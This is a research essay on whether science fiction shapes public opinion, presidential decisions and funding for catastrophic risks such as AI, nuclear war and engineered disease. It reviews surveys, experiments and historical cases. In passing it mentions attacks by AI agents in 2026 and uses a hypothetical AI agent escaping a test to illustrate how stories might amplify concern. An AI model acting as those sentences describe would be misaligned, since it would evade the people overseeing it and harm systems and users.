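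Experiments that assign people to watch or read AI fiction are rare, so most researchers compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little.

### What viewers of science fiction think about AI

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans in which people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. This appears to be the University of Texas at Austin study that Hilden cites for the claim that entertainment "strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI". The survey's results do not support such a strong claim.

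In the survey, people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically were somewhat more likely than people who did not to think AI could take over the world (24%, compared with 19%, by the paper's counts). The researchers report a significant relationship, but chance could easily produce a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI, and fewer of them thought it could replace human jobs (54%, compared with 69%). These results fit poorly with the idea that films mainly teach people to fear machines. Many respondents may have had friendlier characters in mind, since more of them associated AI with helpful robots than with killer robots.

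As with the nuclear and climate films, even a strong correlation would not show that the films had changed anyone's mind, since people who already expect a machine takeover may find films about one more believable. Science fiction could also change some viewers' minds without producing a correlation, because any fear it causes could be cancelled out in the data if it also attracts people who like machines.

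Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to identifying a cause by surveying the same people twice. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. How much science fiction people watched did not by itself predict any change in their support for AI, but how often they followed technology news did. Support rose by about 0.3 points more, on a five-point scale, among people who followed it nearly every day than among those who seldom did.

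Science fiction seemed to matter only in combination with other influences. Heavier viewing tended to go with falling support for AI among people who often talked about new technology, but with rising support among those who followed technology news closely. Perhaps friends and journalists help viewers decide what a film implies about real machines, but the survey did not record what anyone said or read.

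Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Many more said "robots", an answer that may or may not have come from a film.

People who watch a lot of science fiction are sometimes more supportive of technologies that it portrays as dangerous. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing a way to upload human minds to computers. The difference remained after adjustment for age, politics, education and several other characteristics. Yet some of the best-known stories about uploading are horror stories, including an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man keeps uploaded minds as prisoners. Viewers who became more absorbed in science fiction were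 also more supportive of making other planets habitable. People who already liked such ideas may have sought out the stories.

### Eight hopes and fears in Britain

A British survey from before ChatGPT shows how familiar the idea of powerful machines already was. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people and asked those who had heard of AI about eight possible futures. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concern to excitement, and "likely" means a score of 8 to 10 for the chance that the statement would come true.

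| What AI might do | Had heard of the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
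| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The more people had heard of an idea, the more people generally thought it likely. The availability heuristic could explain this, but so could sensible reporting, since journalists have good reason to write more about things that are likely to happen. However, people evidently do not need to have heard an idea often to worry about it. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but this worried as many people as the much more familiar prospect of losing jobs to machines.

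Cave and colleagues used the label "Uprising" for the idea that computers will become more powerful than people, but the statement they showed respondents did not mention a rebellion. Someone could agree with it without expecting anything like *The Terminator*. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*.

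### Experiments with killer robots, pictures and a film

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which could choose and attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots". Opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. In an experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction has this effect. According to their summary for Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards.

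Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the question reminding people of the films had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had just answered the question about films. The reminder may therefore have influenced this group. The experiment did not assign how much science fiction people watched, so it cannot show that years of watching it made them oppose the weapons.

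An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the label made no difference to opposition, though it did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were drawing on an existing fear of the weapons rather than creating one. The unease extends beyond the United States. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode et al. (2024) surveyed people in several countries, including France, India and Japan. Many respondents knew little about such weapons, but their views leaned negative and most supported regulation.

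In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) directly tested pictures from films, using the March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans. They randomly assigned people to see the Skynet logo with a Terminator and the villainous robot Ultron, two friendly-looking real robots, pictures representing the digital assistants Siri and Alexa, or no pictures. They also varied whether people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements or neither.

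The pictures alone had no significant effect. The optimistic sentence led to slightly more support for AI than the gloomy one (2.59 against 2.41 on a scale from 0 to 4), but neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film machines with the gloomy sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the optimistic one. The combination of words and pictures explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Glancing at a picture of a Terminator is also very different from watching a two-hour film about one.

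In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with a whole film. They randomly assigned students to watch either *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his robot carer, or a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The final sample had 56 people. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanlike robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to feel a closer connection between such robots and themselves, and those who felt this connection were more willing to buy or use one. The results were much the same two weeks later.

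Random assignment supports a causal conclusion only for the first link in this chain. The film probably did give viewers a clearer idea of robots, but the later links are correlations that something else about the students could explain. The sample was also very small, and the effects of a film about a helpful robot are a poor guide to those of a film about a murderous one.

Frightening fiction can affect attitudes that surveys about AI do not cover. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. If stories about AI have a similar effect, surveys that ask only whether people support the technology could easily miss it.

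A more informative experiment would assign a large and varied sample of people to watch either a film about runaway machines or something unrelated, then question them again months later. Without such an experiment, the best conclusion is that brief reminders of these films barely change most people's views, while the effect of a lifetime of such stories is still largely unknown.

### Do warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out other worries?

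Researchers have tested the effects of news about AI catastrophe more thoroughly than those of fiction, because critics claim that such news distracts people from the harms AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

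Hoes and Gilardi divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. A dash means the paper reports no result.

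| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably pass the usual threshold for statistical significance even if none of the effects were real, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only the two increases in the top row of the table and the 0.18 increase below them remain significant. Catastrophe headlines therefore made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people think it more capable of causing ordinary harm, perhaps because the headlines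 made the technology sound powerful.

The fall of 0.42 in the bottom row is the only sign of crowding out. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, so it can't be dismissed. But the third experiment was larger and found a small rise instead. Its margin of error includes a fall of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not one as large as 0.42.

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had read. They expected the two kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the findings, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

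The result is more convincing because at least one of the researchers, Hoes, does not seem to have been trying to defend warnings of catastrophe. Hoes summarised the finding online as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but accepts the finding, and notes that any bias the phrase reveals would have favoured the opposite result.

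Hoes and Gilardi have shown that concern about one AI risk need not reduce concern about another, which weakens the idea of a fixed "pool of worry". But these experiments test only one form of the distraction argument. People read a few headlines and answered questions straight afterwards, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. The main questions also let people rate every danger highly, whereas editors and foundations have to choose which ones to cover or fund. To test whether one risk crowds out another in coverage or funding, researchers would have to track newspaper space and budgets.

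### Which warnings move people

Warnings about familiar harms may also be better at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations that want stronger public demand for AI regulation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but a test that ranks messages cannot show why one did better than another. Trippenbach and colleagues also think films help people imagine a loss of control but lead them to associate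 it with superhero villains rather than serious policy.

A much more receptive audience attended a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.

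The audience was already worried before the event, when 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% did. People were also asked to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The typical answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 gave a higher figure and six a lower one.

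People who had heard little about the subject changed their minds most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or the experts may have been better at spotting weak arguments.

This was not a controlled experiment. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may have given higher estimates because they thought the speaker wanted them to. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results. At most, the survey suggests that an argument can raise concern in a willing audience without a story. It did not measure whether the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

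### How worried the wider public is

The people at the Harvard talk were much more concerned than other groups who answered the same question. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% agreed in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates.

It is unclear whether public concern has risen. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60% in various polls, and they saw no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risks. Some polls showed more worry about particular harms, such as job losses, while others suggested that concern about AI's harms was declining. All of these polls came before the attacks by AI agents in 2026, which may have changed opinion.

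In the Texas survey of 2020, 49% of people were optimistic about the future of AI and 20% were pessimistic. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They found that 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, so the gap between 49% and 31% does not measure a change in opinion.

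People in the 2025 survey also ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. This may explain why widespread worry about AI does not always lead to pressure on governments.

### Can old films explain new fears?

*The Terminator* was 42 years old in 2026, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* was 58. If people have recently become more worried about AI, films they have known for decades cannot be the only reason. More recent changes could help explain it. Hundreds of millions of people have started using AI, many fear for their jobs, well-known researchers have issued warnings, and AI agents have attacked real computer systems.

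Search data also suggest that events influence public concern more than old science fiction plots do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched for "AI extinction", even after prominent public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to suicides. Parents could easily imagine this harm in their own families, and it was very different from a robot war.

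Fiction could still affect how people react to such events. Suppose half of a population knows the runaway-machine story and half does not, and 50% of each group is worried about AI. A survey would show no effect from the story. Then an AI agent escapes from a test, and worry rises to 70% among people who know the story but only to 60% among the rest. The story would have amplified the reaction to the escape. Bingaman and colleagues found a weak version of this pattern. Pictures of machines from films were associated with the lowest support for AI only when combined with a warning.

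Vicsek and Pinter's interviews suggest that experience of AI can make the films more or less believable. Some students in the later round thought that using chatbots had exposed the films' exaggerations. Others found the old stories more plausible and wondered what might come next if a machine could already hold a fluent conversation. Students in that round also talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions.

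Researchers could test whether science fiction amplifies concern after a serious AI incident by recording what people watch and questioning the same people before and after one. If concern rose much more among heavy viewers of science fiction than among other people, the stories would probably have amplified it. A similar rise in both groups would be harder to interpret, because people who never watch these films usually know their plots.

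## What fiction has done to government decisions and to money for risk work

A film can affect policy without changing most voters' views if one of its viewers is a president. Anecdotes about such viewers are easy to repeat but hard to check, so it helps to ask who reports the influence, what officials were already doing, what changed afterwards, and what else could explain the change. Writers on the subject often cite five American cases, and in all five the government had begun work on the danger before the story appeared.

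### Reagan and *The Day After*

In the popular account, *The Day After* turned President Reagan against nuclear weapons and so led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, quoted by JoBlo, says it sent Reagan "into such a tailspin" that he signed the treaty. The actor Jeff Daniels, who plays Reagan in a new film, writes in *As nuclear tensions spread worldwide, Reagan's lessons are more relevant than ever* (2026) that *The Day After* changed Reagan's view on whether anyone could win a nuclear war. Intondi argues more cautiously in *The Power of Movies, Then and Now* (2024) that the film and the nuclear freeze campaign together helped change Reagan's course.

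*The Day After* clearly upset Reagan, but he treated it as support for his existing policy. He watched a tape of the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary on 10 October 1983 that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". The lesson he drew was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration would use it to show why "we must keep on doing what we're doing".

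The dates also weaken Daniels's case. According to an article in Boston Review, Reagan told reporters in March 1982 that he did not believe a nuclear war could have any winners. In April, a year and a half before he saw the film, he said on the radio that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He had proposed the treaty's central idea, that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles in Europe, in November 1981. He did so largely to calm protests there, and some of his officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

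Meyer also cites a biographer who supposedly saw Reagan "flip out" after watching the film. The biographer is presumably Edmund Morris, who became Reagan's authorised biographer only in 1985 and probably relied on Reagan's diary.

If the film affected policy, the effect most likely shows in a speech of 16 January 1984, in which Reagan said that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. He gave the speech three months after seeing the film, but he had other reasons to be worried that autumn. On 18 November he attended a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he found "most sobering", and discussed new channels to Moscow because he thought Soviet leaders were "paranoid about being attacked". Earlier that month the Soviet Union had reacted with alarm to Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that simulated the start of a nuclear war.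 According to the National Security Archive, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled that this was on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia.

Reagan wrote in his memoir that the war-plan briefing resembled the film in several ways. The film may have made the plan easier to picture, as people who value these stories would expect, but no known record separates its effect from that of the briefing or Able Archer.

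Historians can explain the treaty without the film. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (Leffler, 2018) emphasises Reagan's long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons, his growing understanding of Soviet fears and his rapport with Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Its main text does not mention *The Day After*. The Boston Review article gives more credit to protesters, nervous allies and Congress, which funded only 50 of the 200 new long-range missiles Reagan wanted. If that is right, the film might have helped indirectly by strengthening the protests, but surveys found it hardly changed Americans' views on arms control.

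The treaty also needed Soviet agreement. The National Security Archive (2016) traces the treaty partly to Gorbachev's proposal of January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons, which Reagan welcomed over the objections of many officials. The deadlock ended in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's planned missile shield. Reagan's reaction to a film in 1983 cannot explain that decision.

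### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw the film when it came out in June 1983. The main source for what followed is the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (excerpted by Barnes & Noble). At a White House meeting, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* dates the question to 8 June. Vessey replied a week later, "the problem is much worse than you think." According to Kaplan, this exchange led to a series of studies and meetings and, in September 1984, a presidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

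Declassified papers support part of this account. According to an official's cover note to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The new draft also covered computers, which the official said "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* lists another change, a steering group with power to approve a combined security budget.

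The order of events therefore fits Kaplan's story. But the cover note mentions neither the film nor Reagan's question, so the link between Vessey's answer and the new group rests on Kaplan's reporting. The government also had other reasons to act. The Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. The final text of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) justifies the change on the grounds that telecommunications and computing were merging. In the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that teenagers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

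A House subcommittee also played a clip from *WarGames* at a hearing that September. The GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found the directive broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations. Some of the film's influence on the directive may have come through Congress, but the subcommittee also had real computer break-ins to discuss.

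The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had warned about break-ins to shared computers since 1967. Through the film, his warning reached a president who had apparently not heard it in sixteen years of reports and committees. Vessey then passed the question to people who already knew the answer. Kaplan (2016) reports that he gave it to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham became the directive's main author.

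That may help to explain why the directive that followed Reagan's question gave the NSA so large a role. Kaplan writes that it put the agency in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including private ones. This seems too strong, since a late draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* says only that the government would encourage and assist private companies. Even so, Representative Jack Brooks objected to giving such powers to an agency that the law barred from spying on Americans. Congress overrode the directive with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which kept the goal of protecting government computers but had a civilian agency set the standards for unclassified ones.

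### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Lentzos and colleagues repeat a story from *Germs* (2001), a book by three *New York Times* journalists. President Clinton asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether someone could make smallpox more harmful by combining it with another microbe. Venter said that they could, and that a new novel, *The Cobra Event*, described such a case. Clinton read it in early 1998. He also liked a Patricia Cornwell novel about mutant smallpox and Tom Clancy's *Rainbow Six*, in which extremists plan to wipe out humanity with a form of Ebola.

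Clinton asked his question before he heard of the novel, so he was already worried about engineered disease. *Rainbow Six* came out in August 1998, too late to have prompted the first measures that people connect with his reading. In April 1998 he discussed the threat with a group of scientists, including Venter, and in May he announced a national stockpile of vaccines and medicines. Congress provided $51 million to start it. In January 1999 he proposed spending nearly $1.4 billion on defence against chemical and biological terrorism, more than twice as much as two years earlier.

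These increases had many other causes. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground and Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. Defectors had described the huge Soviet programme. Congress passed a law in 1996 to train emergency workers for such attacks, and in December 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. In March 1998 officials rehearsed a response to an attack with an engineered virus, and the exercise went badly.

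Lentzos and colleagues themselves call such stories anecdotes. The novel may have persuaded Clinton to ask for more money, or to ask sooner. But a real attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, had a much larger effect. American spending on civilian biodefence rose afterwards from less than $1 billion a year to about $4 billion.

### *Deep Impact*, *Armageddon* and the search for asteroids

The 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* showed a comet and an asteroid, respectively, threatening the Earth. In an interview that skluug quotes, Toby Ord describes asteroid detection as a political success. He says that a comet's collision with Jupiter made news, and that the films then "made quite a splash" and coincided with growing support. Ord does not say that the films caused this support, and that would be difficult to argue because the collision had made news before they came out.

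| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The House of Representatives asks the space agency NASA to study how to find more asteroids that could hit the Earth |
| 1992 | The study proposes an international search called the Spaceguard Survey |
| July 1994 | Fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and a House committee asks NASA for a plan to find large objects within ten years |
| March 1998 | Astronomers report that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then rule it out a day later |
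| 8 May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| 21 May 1998 | NASA tells a House subcommittee that it aims to find 90% of nearby objects more than a kilometre wide within ten years |
| 1 July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens |

*Armageddon* came too late to affect NASA's commitment. *Deep Impact* opened 13 days before the hearing and may have made the subject more topical, but Congress had already spent eight years asking for a search. The film and the policy also had a common source. Gene and Carolyn Shoemaker, who helped discover the comet that hit Jupiter, advised the makers of *Deep Impact*, and Gene Shoemaker led the committee that planned NASA's search.

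NASA roughly doubled its spending on the search for near-Earth asteroids in 1998, to about $3 million a year. *Armageddon*, released that year, cost about $140 million to make. The search budget grew much faster between 2009 and 2014, from $4 million to $40 million, more than a decade after *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* came out.

A clearer example of fiction's influence is the name of the Spaceguard Survey, which comes from a warning system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973). The scientists who borrowed the name had evidently read Clarke, but this does not show that they would have acted differently without him.

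### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they were training the most powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

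Reed was in a position to know, but he was describing Biden's mood rather than a decision. The White House had published principles for the use of AI in 2022, and Biden discussed the risks with company executives in May 2023 and with outside experts in June. The film opened in the United States on 12 July. Nine days later the White House announced it was already developing an executive order.

Reed also mentioned fake pictures of Biden and his dog, and software that could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. The order directed officials to develop ways of labelling AI-made content, which addresses those fakes more directly than it addresses the Entity. Nobody has pointed to a clause that would be missing if Biden had not seen the film. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

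### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the cases by how well the evidence supports an effect on policy. If it ranked them by evidence of an effect on the viewer, *The Day After* would come first, because Reagan recorded his reaction the day he watched it.

| Rank | Case | Best evidence of an effect on policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *WarGames* | Reagan asked a question about the plot, and within three months a working group had a draft that extended an existing policy to computers | No published document connects the question to the group |
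| 2 | *The Cobra Event* | Journalists report that Clinton took it seriously, and spending rose soon afterwards | Real attacks, defectors and earlier laws all pushed the same way |
| 3 | *The Day After* | Reagan became more conciliatory within three months | He drew the opposite lesson, and several other events alarmed him |
| 4 | *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* | NASA set a firm goal days after the first film opened | Congress had asked for a search since 1990 |
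| 5 | *Mission: Impossible* | An aide says that the film added to Biden's worries | The order was already in preparation |

The last two are close, but the asteroid films rank higher because NASA's budget changed at about the right time, while everything in the AI order can be explained without the film.

There is no good evidence that fiction reversed a policy in any of these cases. *WarGames* comes closest to changing a policy's direction, since the rewritten directive covered computers and the 1977 one did not, but the Pentagon was already working on computer security. Fiction more plausibly affects timing and urgency, because a president has many problems to choose from and a story can make one of them a higher priority.

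Stories might also influence which version of a danger officials prepare for. Clinton's favourite novels were all about deliberate attacks, and his new funding was for defence against terrorism rather than natural epidemics. But the Tokyo attack would also have given officials reason to focus on terrorism, and a stockpile of medicines can be useful in an attack or a natural epidemic.

Another difficulty is that people remember the films that seem to have mattered. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* reports that on the night ABC broadcast *The Day After*, he watched *The Adventures of Robin Hood*. Its writer was compiling lists of every film presidents had seen in office. Researchers could use such lists to check how often a president watched a disaster film and took no action on the risk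 it depicted. Without that comparison, they can't rule out that two or three suggestive cases among hundreds of screenings are coincidences.

Officials can take notice of a film without being influenced by it. The Pentagon's missile defence agency wrote a memo about *A House of Dynamite* to prepare its leaders to rebut the film, and the memo did not propose any change to the missile defence system.

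### Does money follow stories?

If stories attracted money, the dangers that writers dramatise most often would tend to receive the most. Nobody has a reliable count of the stories, but nuclear war probably has the most well-known ones, and machines escaping human control are one of the most familiar plots in popular culture. Lentzos and colleagues name about 40 novels, films, television series and games about biological weapons, but call the subject a niche interest. Climate change has inspired fewer famous films than any of the other three.

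The spending figures below are the most comparable available, but they measure different things. The climate figures come from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, and the ClimateWorks Foundation, which tracks donations. The rest combine government budgets with rough estimates by people who follow the grants.

| Risk | How often dramatised | Public money | Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
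| Nuclear war | Very often | About $2.6 billion for American work against the spread of nuclear weapons (2024) | $30–50 million a year (early 2020s) |
| Engineered disease | Often | About $2.8 billion for the main American programmes that develop and store medical defences (2024) | Tens of millions a year from the largest specialist donor |
| Climate change | Less often | Just under half of the $1.9 trillion that the world invested in 2023 | $9–16 billion (2023) |
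| AI | Very often | About £66 million a year for Britain's AI Security Institute (2025) | Somewhat over $100 million (2024) |

The risks with the most famous stories do not necessarily get the most money. Climate change has the fewest famous stories and by far the most money, while AI has some of the best-known stories and the least public money. Skluug also asked how one of the most famous threats in fiction could be among the most neglected in reality.

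These figures don't show that stories drive money away, because most climate spending goes on things such as solar farms, railways and efficient buildings, which are useful or profitable for other reasons. A government cannot buy protection from nuclear war in the same way. The nuclear powers spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Supporters of deterrence would count that as spending on safety, while disarmament campaigners would count it as part of the danger. Including it would put nuclear war far ahead of engineered disease and AI in spending. The AI figures leave out what companies spend on making their own systems safe, and they may be well out of date. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI's foundation promised $25 billion for medical research and protection against AI's risks, without saying how it would divide the money.

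Four risks are also too few for this test. Four things can be ordered in 24 ways, so even an exact match between the ranking by number of stories and the ranking by money would have a 1 in 24 chance of happening by accident. A different way of counting stories could easily change the order.

Changes over time within a single risk are more informative, and they seem to follow real events more closely than they follow films. Spending on biodefence jumped after the anthrax letters. Britain set up its AI institute in 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT and 39 years after *The Terminator*. Private money for nuclear policy fell. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided nearly half of it, decided in 2021 to leave the field. It was making its last grants in 2023, while *Oppenheimer* earned more than $900 million in cinemas.

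## Whether resemblance to science fiction damages the credibility of risk work

Few people will fund work on a danger, or change a policy because of it, unless they trust whoever describes it. Science fiction could weaken that trust. Listeners may dismiss a true warning because it sounds like a film, and researchers may lose trust if they publicise their findings as a studio publicises a film, with frightening pictures and a well-timed release. Stressing how the real danger differs from the film version might prevent dismissal, but a researcher who wants to avoid a reputation for showmanship would do better to publish in a journal first and be frank about the uncertainties.

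The astronomer Carl Sagan complained in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that some policymakers dismissed the idea of extinction through nuclear war as alarmist, and that popular works on the theme, such as *On the Beach*, had a bad reputation. But he agreed that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. His critics accused him of failing to meet those standards.

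### Nuclear winter in the Sunday papers

The theory of nuclear winter began almost by accident. In 1982 the environmental journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere. *Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) reports that Crutzen and his colleague John Birks found much less damage to the ozone layer than expected, because the superpowers had replaced their biggest bombs with smaller ones. They then happened to think about smoke, and quick calculations showed that burning cities and forests could turn noon into twilight.

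Sagan and four colleagues worked out how much colder this would make the ground. The group became known as TTAPS, from the initials of its members' surnames. In its main scenario, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosions, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month or so. The public heard about it in stages:

| Date in 1983 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Almost 100 scientists discuss the findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
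| 30 October | *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, carries Sagan's article |
| 31 October | A two-day conference opens in Washington, with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow |
| 20 November | ABC broadcasts *The Day After*, and Sagan joins the televised discussion that follows |
| 23 December | The journal *Science* publishes the TTAPS paper |

Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account, points out that the conference organisers had hired a public relations firm in April. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), published in *Parade*, Sagan wrote that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, so the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to deter each other. Published figures for *Parade*'s reach range from 10 million to 80 million. Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023) describes the article's paintings of a darkening Earth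 and a box headed "Something you can do", which suggested writing to the American and Soviet leaders.

Sagan had presented the findings to other scientists in April, and Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that *Science* had accepted the paper, so some critics were wrong to claim that he simply bypassed peer review. But scientists who had not seen a draft had to wait nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article to read the full calculations. By then Sagan had discussed nuclear war with Henry Kissinger and Robert McNamara on a television panel that immediately followed *The Day After*, the most-watched disaster film of the decade (Physics World, *The Day After 35 years later*, 2018).

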